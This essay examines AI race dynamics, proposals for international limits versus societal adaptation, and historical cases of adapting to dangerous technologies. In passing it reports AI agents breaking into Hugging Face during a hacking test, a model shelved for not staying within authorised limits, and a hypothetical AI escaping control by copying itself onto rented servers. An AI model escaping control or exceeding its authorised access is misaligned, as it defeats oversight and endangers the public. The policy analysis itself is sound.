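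The model is least reassuring when the gain from cheating is enormous. If the winner could permanently dominate every rival, the gain might be 300 instead of 3, and with a 30% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. A state that had already won could also ignore the penalty, so detection would have to come while the cheating state was still weak enough to punish. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), agrees that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. It mentions severe economic sanctions as a starting point but notes that there are few concrete proposals.

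### What if winning is also losing?

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that winning the race is worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every intellectual field. They start with the payoffs as supporters of a race see them, then revise them in steps. Each row below shows what the four possible outcomes are worth to one side.

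| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation limits the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A race to build AGI is worth less to the rivals in it because AGI could lead to catastrophe in several largely independent ways. The AI could seize power, or its owner could misuse it. A frightened rival could start a war to stop AGI from being built. Rapid disruption could break one institution after another, or people could gradually hand over control. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the danger of the AI seizing power. Racing also leaves researchers less time with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

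Racing alone is less valuable because being first may not be enough. A country might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, who can narrow that lead by stealing a model's parameters or sabotaging the data centre that trains it.

In the last row, each side does best if both hold back, so neither wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt. Holding back alone is still the worst outcome, so each side needs some confidence in the other. With these numbers, a side that thinks the other will hold back with probability *q* expects 5*q* from holding back and 1 + 2*q* from racing, so it does better by holding back if *q* is more than one third. Inspections, open channels and shared research can raise that confidence even without penalties.

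The result depends heavily on the last step. In the third row, racing is still the safer choice, since it does as well as restraint if the other side holds back and better if the other side races. Only the rise from 3 to 5 changes this, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify it by the benefits they expect from cooperation and perhaps deterrence. They say readers should give the exact numbers little weight. But much of the disagreement with supporters of racing is over whether cooperation would bring those benefits.

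The risk of losing control of AI supports the same conclusion more directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three ways a race could go wrong for the United States: China could win, the race could provoke a war that turned nuclear, or AI could escape human control, in which case no country would have won. A government convinced that winning would destroy it too would have no reason to cheat on an agreement. It would still need to make sure that the other government was equally convinced.

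Governments do not seem convinced. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. The Cold War phrase for this attitude was "Better dead than Red". A government that considers losing to a rival about as bad as extinction may decide that a dangerous race is the better option.

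There is more encouraging evidence about China. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not clearly racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has even allowed some exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. However, American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

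So nobody knows which game the two governments are playing, and each may be wrong about the other. This uncertainty favours binding terms. An agreement with inspections and penalties would work in an assurance game, where it would give each side confidence that the other will comply, and it might also work in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement based on trust would fail if one side secretly believed it could win safely.

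The case for a lasting limit on capabilities is weaker than the case for cooperation in general. Rendall and colleagues doubt such a limit would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. They put more hope in shared safety research, which could succeed even if treaties fail, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A two-player model also leaves out everyone else. If many groups can build a dangerous system, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome, whatever the United States and China have agreed.

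States could also try to restrain one another by threat alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a regime in which each power stands ready to sabotage any rival project that aims at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but they worry about what happens if AI projects become hard to sabotage by stealth. States would then have to threaten missile strikes instead, and a government might attack a data centre because it was mistaken about what was happening inside. One advantage of an agreement over deterrence is that inspectors could correct such a mistake before an attack.

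### What companies do without binding terms

If holding back alone puts a company at a disadvantage, companies are likely to abandon voluntary limits when competition intensifies, and to some extent they have. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

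In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Both positions are understandable for a company that cannot control its competitors. But if every company's restraint depends on what the others do, one reckless release can lead them all to relax their limits.

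In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but coordinating the industry's pace requires other companies to take part.

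Later that month Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026). In terms of the model, the penalty for breaking it is whatever embarrassment the company would suffer. All six companies are American, so even a strict version would not have restrained a Chinese developer.

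Some evidence from the summer of 2026 points the other way. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

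A simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict any of this. The companies gave up time and probably money though no law or treaty required it, which suggests that they sometimes fear their own systems more than falling behind. But the pauses in training that had ended by October lasted only weeks, and OpenAI will decide for itself when to end the one that began in September. Competitors did not wait while OpenAI dealt with the September incident. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop to deal with its own failure, but they give little reason to expect several companies to hold back for years from something profitable that has not yet gone wrong.

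National law could close part of this gap by binding all American companies equally, but only a treaty could bind their foreign rivals as well.

### The danger of too much control

The main objection to the vulnerable world argument is that the measures needed to prevent a catastrophe could be as bad as the catastrophe. Bostrom himself describes what policing against easy mass destruction might involve. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software would classify what each person was doing and pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who could send the police or a drone. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output.

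Bostrom raises many of the objections himself. Such powers could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority suppress every unusual way of life. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology captured it, there might be no other country left to show a better way. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the risks overall, and he recommends starting with narrower measures, such as closer tracking of dangerous biological materials. But he allows that a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would suffice for the hypothesis, which will alarm anyone who worries about concentrated power.

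The economist Robin Hanson thinks Bostrom gives these dangers too little attention. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2018), a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson complains that Bostrom looks for new advantages of stronger governance without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. He cites the lawyers' maxim that "bad cases make bad law" and argues that extreme, unlikely scenarios exist on both sides, since a world government could also go catastrophically wrong, and are very hard to weigh against each other. Hanson had also seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage.

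That last point applies to Type-1 vulnerabilities, not to a race between powerful states or companies, and we cannot tell from a 2018 post what AI has changed since. The point about extreme scenarios is harder to answer, and it is a reason to prefer agreements that would still be tolerable if the feared catastrophe turned out to be impossible.

Nielsen shares this fear, and sums up the bargain as escaping destruction only to live under Big Brother. He suspects there are other ways out, and asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves ordinary liberties intact. He is somewhat hopeful because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and served the regime rather than the public, so better designs remain largely untried. Whether such surveillance is possible is still a research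 question, so it cannot yet be relied on as a safeguard.

Supporters of an AI agreement reply that it would require far less than Bostrom's general solution, with no world government and no cameras worn around people's necks. Under a treaty on large-scale AI training, inspectors would monitor data centres and chips, not most people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developing the most advanced AI may continue to require large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. The treaty could even reduce the pressure for mass surveillance, because if nobody develops a capability for mass destruction, the police don't need to watch everyone who might use it.

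Racing also risks tyranny. Its supporters hope AI will give their country a decisive advantage over all others, which would itself be an extreme concentration of power. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

How well this reply works depends on the kind of agreement. Mutual inspection of large training runs spreads power between the parties, since each can check the other, whereas the single international laboratory that some people propose, with a monopoly on advanced AI, would concentrate it. As algorithms improve, a treaty that at first covered only a few giant data centres might also have to cover much smaller ones to stay effective, which is the escalation that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. The narrow agreement is therefore easiest to defend as a way to gain time, with a fixed limit on whom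 it may monitor.

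## The case for doing both

If an agreement mainly gains time, its value depends on what people do with that time. This is one reason many writers treat limits and adaptation as complements. They also argue that limits let some things through, that only a few actors usually have a dangerous capability at first, and that preparing together could make a later agreement easier to reach. They disagree about whether limits or adaptation should come first.

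### Limits leak

Bernardi and colleagues argue that limits on capability will not contain everything, partly because training gets cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had used.

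Safeguards built into a model also fail. Some developers leave them out. The French company Mistral did this with some models so that users could add their own moderation, and some countries will probably keep allowing developers to do so. A small team with a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Models can also leak online, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

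A treaty could leak in the same way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without approval.

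Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that reduces the computing needed for training, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A single discovery can also disrupt the trend. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

If some dangerous capability will get past international limits, society needs a way to deal with it. Suppose, for illustration, the limits stop nine dangerous attempts in ten and society's defences stop nine in ten of the rest. Only one attempt in a hundred then succeeds, as long as the limits and the defences don't fail for the same reason. Nobody knows the real figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends resilience as an extra layer of protection but describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

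Better defences also affect how strict a limit needs to be. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model can be above or below the threshold of unacceptable risk, depending on how much harm the society receiving it can absorb. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA can tolerate a model that would be too dangerous elsewhere. But an open-weight model reaches every country at once, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, therefore argues that preparation should reinforce controls on developers rather than replace them.

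### Spending the adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts most of the argument for strict controls but rejects its conclusion. She agrees with four premises:

1. AI is getting better at coding and at scientific research.
2. These skills could eventually make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
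3. There are enough malicious people in the world that some will try.
4. Society cannot yet reliably stop them, and one success could be catastrophic.

Many people conclude that only strict, lasting nonproliferation can manage the danger. Toner is thinking especially of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding models' parameters and building in safeguards.

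Her objection depends on a distinction between two targets for policy. A frontier target is whatever the best model can do at a given time. The best model costs more to train each year, so few organisations can build it and a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. Terrorists need an ability of this kind, not the best model. It gets cheaper after it first appears, and something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

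Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Some supporters of open-weight models conclude from this that governments should leave access alone. Toner replies that doing so would not reduce the danger. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could train the operators of power and water systems, put the best models into defensive software before attackers get equivalents, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

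Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a new capability, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting which capabilities are coming. Toner thought one buffer had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Anthropic has since tried something very similar. On 7 April 2026 it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it broadly. It gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could get ahead before less responsible developers had similar models, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The scheme shows that a company may create a buffer at its own expense. But it didn't require competitors to wait,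 and organisations outside it benefit only if the repairs reach them. A binding rule on release could make the buffer more predictable, so people who favour adaptation have a reason to want one.

Toner accepts that her strategy could fail. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She excludes loss of control from her argument because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. She also sees some promise in chip features that could help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Her case against lasting nonproliferation therefore doesn't extend to a treaty on frontier AI.

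Toner assumes that capabilities will keep getting cheaper, but this may not hold. They get cheaper because of research that Scher and colleagues want to stop. If that research stopped, a buffer might last for decades. But governments would have to police what researchers work on, and her objection to intrusive controls would apply to laboratories as well as to chips.

### Buying time with an agreement

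An agreement could give society time that no single company can. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) illustrates this with a story set in the late 2020s, presented as plausible but not as a forecast. An AI system escapes its developer's control, copies itself onto rented servers and brings down critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people. The United States and China would both like to stop developing more powerful systems, but each fears that the other will carry on. They agree to restrict the size of new training runs, which gives both countries more time to work on technical safety and help society adapt.

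How much time a pause gains depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They want a worldwide halt that could last decades, mainly so that researchers can learn to make superintelligence safe. They expect governments would also need at least several years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

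People who favour doing both don't think that society can manage by adaptation alone, because some attacks may always be much cheaper than the defence against them. A pause would be most useful against dangers that have not yet appeared. It would not recall an open-weight model already on thousands of computers, so adaptation is the only response left for those models.

Society would also have to keep adapting while an agreement was in force. Lennart Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. Finke considers progress in "preparedness", which covers both safety research and societal resilience, as a possible condition for raising the cap. The end of the agreement would then depend partly on adaptation. But nobody has a good way to measure that progress,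 and governments might not use the time well. Finke also warns that developers who expect a limit to expire on a fixed date could spend the interval getting ready for a burst of development. A government that signs an agreement to gain time should therefore fund preparedness from the start.

### Preparing together

AI companies' safety policies mostly describe how they will prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the policies neglect what everyone would do if prevention failed. Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's servers but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The developer, the cloud providers and the regulators might each have a plan without knowing the others' plans, and they would have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis. Preparation is also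 a collective action problem, because whoever kept staff on standby or slowed a release would bear the cost.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write emergency scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Lessons from drills and real incidents would improve the scenarios. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The smallest useful version needs only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

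Nuclear safety and public health have comparable arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so that countries do not have to argue about terms in an emergency. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain health threats within a set time, although many states are not yet able to do all they have promised.

This kind of preparation might help a later agreement by making each side easier to predict. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to together contribute enough to avert a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player expecting less from the others. Exchanging plans would reduce doubts about what others will do, though it would not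 reveal the threshold.

Mengesha thinks binding global rules are unrealistic for now and would start within one country, or between friendly countries such as the United States and Britain, with procedures compatible enough to be combined later. Scher and colleagues also want to begin with confidence-building and transparency, because arms control has grown in stages. Cooperation on emergencies could plausibly lead to cooperation on limits, but states could run joint exercises for years and still refuse to limit anything. Mengesha also admits that companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, which would make everyone feel safer than they were. Joint preparation is cheap and useful enough to be worth doing even if no treaty follows.

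### Three versions of the combined view

Toner holds the first version, in which adaptation comes first and limits are temporary. She would accept delaying the release of a dangerous capability, as long as people use the delay to build defences. Bernardi and colleagues take a similar position, but they present adaptation as a complement to limits and do not rank the two.

Scher and colleagues hold the second version, in which countries reach an agreement first and societies adapt during the pause. They think better defences are worth having but cannot make it safe to continue towards superintelligence.

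The third version is to use different tools for different risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends changing security policy as soon as tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, before anyone deploys it. Policy on jobs and education can wait for measurable changes in employment and wages, on the assumption that this disruption will take years. Toner's distinction between misuse and loss of control fits this approach, since it allows adaptation to be used against terrorists and an agreement to be used for the most advanced systems.

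It is not always clear which risk a model poses. Anthropic restricted Mythos because attackers could misuse it. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat it as a loss-of-control risk instead. If both concerns are justified, governments need both social adaptation and binding international coordination for the same model.

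In its first year, a government that followed each version might do the following.

| Version | Preparation at home | Limits and diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation first | Measure weak points, such as how quickly organisations install security repairs and how large medical stockpiles are, as Gandhi and colleagues suggest; train infrastructure operators; screen DNA orders | Have developers test models before release and release risky capabilities in stages |
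| Agreement first | Locate AI chips and record who owns them; protect whistleblowers; fund safety research | Start confidence-building between the United States and China; develop verification methods; negotiate limits on training |
| Different tools for different risks | Collect frequent data on jobs and wages; fund defences against misuse | Get access to test frontier models before deployment; use negotiations for dangers that no country can handle alone |

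The two views are largely compatible, and a government could start on better defences and testing without deciding which is right. They conflict over whether to delay an agreement. Scher and colleagues fear that if governments wait, chips will spread, states may build secret facilities and an agreement will become much harder to monitor. Toner fears that controls would grow more intrusive as they became less effective. Funding verification research now is sensible under either view, because it would keep an agreement possible without committing anyone to sign it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres almost immediately, but that most other methods need years of development.

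## How well societies have adapted to past technologies

Whether a government can safely wait for an agreement depends partly on how well societies cope with a dangerous technology. People who favour relying on adaptation can point to many technologies that once seemed alarming and now seem ordinary. Steam boilers, textile machinery, cars, leaded petrol and the musket make a fairer test than a list of successes, because some of them went badly. For each one, it helps to ask what harm came first, how long adaptation took, what brought it about and who was harmed in the meantime.

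### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats spread along American rivers from the 1810s, and their boilers sometimes burst. Explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848, according to an estimate quoted in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Most boilers burst at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Few people understood this at the time. According to one popular theory, the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded.

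American states regulated steamboats before Congress did. Alabama required inspections from 1826, by which time the country had lost 41% of all the steamboats ever built. Five other states followed within a decade. But each state's law covered only travel inside that state, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the laws as virtually ineffective. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), steamboat owners opposed regulation, people disagreed about what caused the explosions, and Congress was unsure how far it could interfere with private property. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law that summer. It passed a much stricter one in 1852.

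| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for inspections | The boat's owner, at $5 each, which was the inspector's only income | The government |
| What inspectors checked | The Act set no criteria | Boilers had to pass a yearly water-pressure test at one and a half times their working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch |
| Who could run the engine | Anyone the owner hired | Inspectors could license engineers and pilots |
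| After an explosion | The explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence | Congress dropped this rule at the owners' urging |

In 1838 the U.S. Congress barred anyone with a stake in making boilers from inspecting them, but it required inspectors to act only "when called upon". Because the owner paid them, inspectors had little reason to be strict, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

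Langlois and colleagues detected an effect from the 1852 Act but not from the 1838 Act. On the western rivers, boiler explosions killed an average of about 0.096 people per million person-miles in the eight years to 1852, and about 0.028 in the next eight. But explosions per person-mile had already roughly halved between the early 1830s and the late 1840s, as builders improved their boilers and owners fitted pumps that worked while the boat was docked. To estimate what would have happened without the 1852 Act, Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward. They got 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853 and 0.0037 in 1860, compared with an actual rate of 0.0022 in both years. The law therefore seems to have brought forward by more than seven years a level of safety that the boats might eventually have reached anyway. Better pumps spread at about the same time, so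 it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to the law.

Those years mattered because traffic was growing fast. People travelled about 50 million miles on western steamboats in 1825 and about 2 billion in 1852. Travel became safer per mile, but yearly deaths from explosions still rose from about 30 to almost 240. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act passed. The western figures imply fewer than 400 deaths in 1851 and 1852 combined, so the figure of 700 may include deaths on other waters or be too high. Passengers and crew suffered the harm, and few of them or their families sued, partly because many owners were too poor to pay damages.

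Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research did more for boiler safety than federal rules. Between 1831 and 1836, the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boiler explosions. Its researchers blew up test boilers and disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000 in 1849.

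The United States took about a century to adapt to the high-pressure boiler. The 1852 Act did not end boiler explosions. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prisons. The Act also did not cover boilers on land. After a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people, the state wrote detailed rules for boilers. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code that states could adopt as law.

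### Textile machinery and Engels' pause

The first harm from machines in British textile mills was to workers' livelihoods. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009) found in *Engels’ pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and raised profits, which the owners invested. Once there was enough capital to go with the technology, wages grew along with output.

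How far wages lagged behind output during the Industrial Revolution is disputed. Using newer estimates, Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real wages by about 12%. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. Crafts also argues that labour's share of national income did not fall after 1800. Real wages grew more slowly than output because the prices of goods workers made, such as cotton cloth, fell faster than the prices of the goods they bought. He concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not an example of machines badly cutting labour's share, as many fear AI will.

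But an average can hide severe losses for one group, so Crafts's figures are consistent with what happened to handloom weavers. The spinning machines of the late 18th century made yarn cheap, and weavers prospered for a while because the yarn still had to be woven into cloth. Then factories adopted the power loom. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that a handloom weaver's weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' wages stayed at around 120. A weaver's weekly income would have bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) puts handloom weavers at 10% of the male workforce in 1820.

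The weavers could not simply change jobs. In 1820 there were 240,000 handloom weavers, and cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers. Many who eventually left went into other hand trades, such as stocking knitting, and pushed wages down there too. They could not press for help either, because fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832 and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively. Recovery came with more capital, new kinds of work from the railway age onwards and, later, unions and a wider vote. By many estimates, it took longer than an average working life.

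Some of the people harmed were outside Britain. Lancashire's mills depended on American cotton, which enslaved people grew and picked, and the American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson complain that some economic historians leave this out. A judgement about how well one country adapted can easily miss harm to people elsewhere.

### Cars

The car is the most encouraging of the five cases. According to figures from Langlois and colleagues, American road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 18 in the mid-1920s to 6.0 in 1957, 5.5 in 1967 and 2.6 in 1987. Most of the fall came before 1966, when Congress passed the first national law on vehicle safety. But progress had almost stopped by then. The rate fell by 8% in the ten years to 1967 and by 39% in the next ten. The oil crisis and lower speed limits of the 1970s probably contributed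 to this faster fall, so it can't all be attributed to the new law.

Britain was slow to adopt individual road safety measures. Drivers needed a licence from 1904, but new drivers did not have to pass a test until 1935. Parliament set a legal alcohol limit for drivers, with roadside breath tests, in 1967. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but British drivers did not have to wear one until 1983. Road deaths in Britain fell from almost 8,000 in 1966 to about 1,600 in 2023, despite far more traffic. Pedestrians suffered much of the early harm without getting the benefit of a car. Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the later fall in pedestrian deaths to speed limits, safety campaigns and people's own caution.

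The adaptation is also incomplete. About 1.2 million people still die on the world's roads each year, most of them in poorer countries, where roads, vehicles and policing are often worse.

### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The makers suspended sales in 1925. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then examined garage workers and drivers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended more research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the industry paid for most of that research for the next four decades.

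Factories soon learned to handle the compound more safely, so obvious poisonings became rarer. The larger harm came from exhaust, which spread lead through the air and soil and gradually damaged children's brains. Parents could not connect a child's difficulties at school with passing cars. Scientists had to learn to measure small amounts of lead before they could show how much people were absorbing. The United States began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980.

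Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. No treaty had required it to stop. The United Nations ran a voluntary campaign from 2002. The campaign could succeed because a country that removes lead from its petrol protects its own children whatever its neighbours do. Persuading a country to do this is much easier than persuading it to give up something that makes it safer or stronger than a rival.

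### Muskets in New Zealand

Traders and whalers brought muskets to New Zealand in the early 1800s. Māori tribes had long fought one another, and a few slow, inaccurate guns made little difference at first. Around 1807 the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took some muskets into battle and lost, because its opponents attacked before the gunmen could reload. The number of muskets then grew, and in 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika returned from England and Sydney with several hundred. His war parties attacked tribes that had few or none.

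The other tribes adapted by arming themselves. They prepared flax and grew potatoes to trade for guns, and they rebuilt their fortified villages with trenches and firing positions. By the late 1830s most tribes had muskets, attacking had become much more dangerous, and the fighting had largely died down. Peacemaking and the spread of Christianity also helped. A common estimate is that the wars killed about 20,000 people out of perhaps 100,000, but both figures are uncertain. Some historians attribute the wars more to old grievances, and to the potato as a food for long campaigns, than to muskets.

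A tribe that declined to buy muskets would have been vulnerable to the tribes that had them, so each had to arm even if all would have been safer without guns. No higher authority could stop the trade, which makes this case more like a race between states than the other four are. The tribes adapted by all acquiring muskets, and that ended the race.

The people who suffered most had no time to adapt. Earlier fighting had driven two Māori tribes from their land, and in 1835 about 900 of their people sailed with guns to the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there had an old law against killing and decided not to fight. The newcomers killed many of them and enslaved the rest, and the Moriori population fell from roughly 1,700 to about 100 by 1862. Moriori descendants live on the islands and elsewhere today.

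### What the successful cases share

Societies adapted best to boilers and cars. Each accident was terrible for its victims but left the rest of society able to respond, and accidents were frequent and public enough to sustain pressure for safer designs and practices. Investigators could usually trace an accident to a cause and then test a remedy. People had decades to do this, and a national government eventually enforced the resulting safety rules.

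| Case | Harm people could survive, see and learn from | Traceable cause | Time to respond | National law with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Yes | In dispute until about 1850 | Decades | Weak in 1838, strong from 1852 |
| Cars | Yes | Yes | Decades | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | Survivable, but hard to see | Only after better measurement | Decades | In the United States, from the 1970s |
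| Textile machinery | Visible, but ruinous for weavers | Largely | Decades | Little that helped weavers |
| Muskets | Visible, but disastrous for some communities | Yes | Often very little | None above the tribes |

Five cases cannot prove that these conditions are necessary, but the failures suggest why each one matters. Lead harmed people for half a century because hardly anyone could see the damage. The weavers' hardship was visible, and Parliament investigated it repeatedly, but the weavers had too little power to get a remedy. This suggests that the people harmed must also have some way to make their government act.

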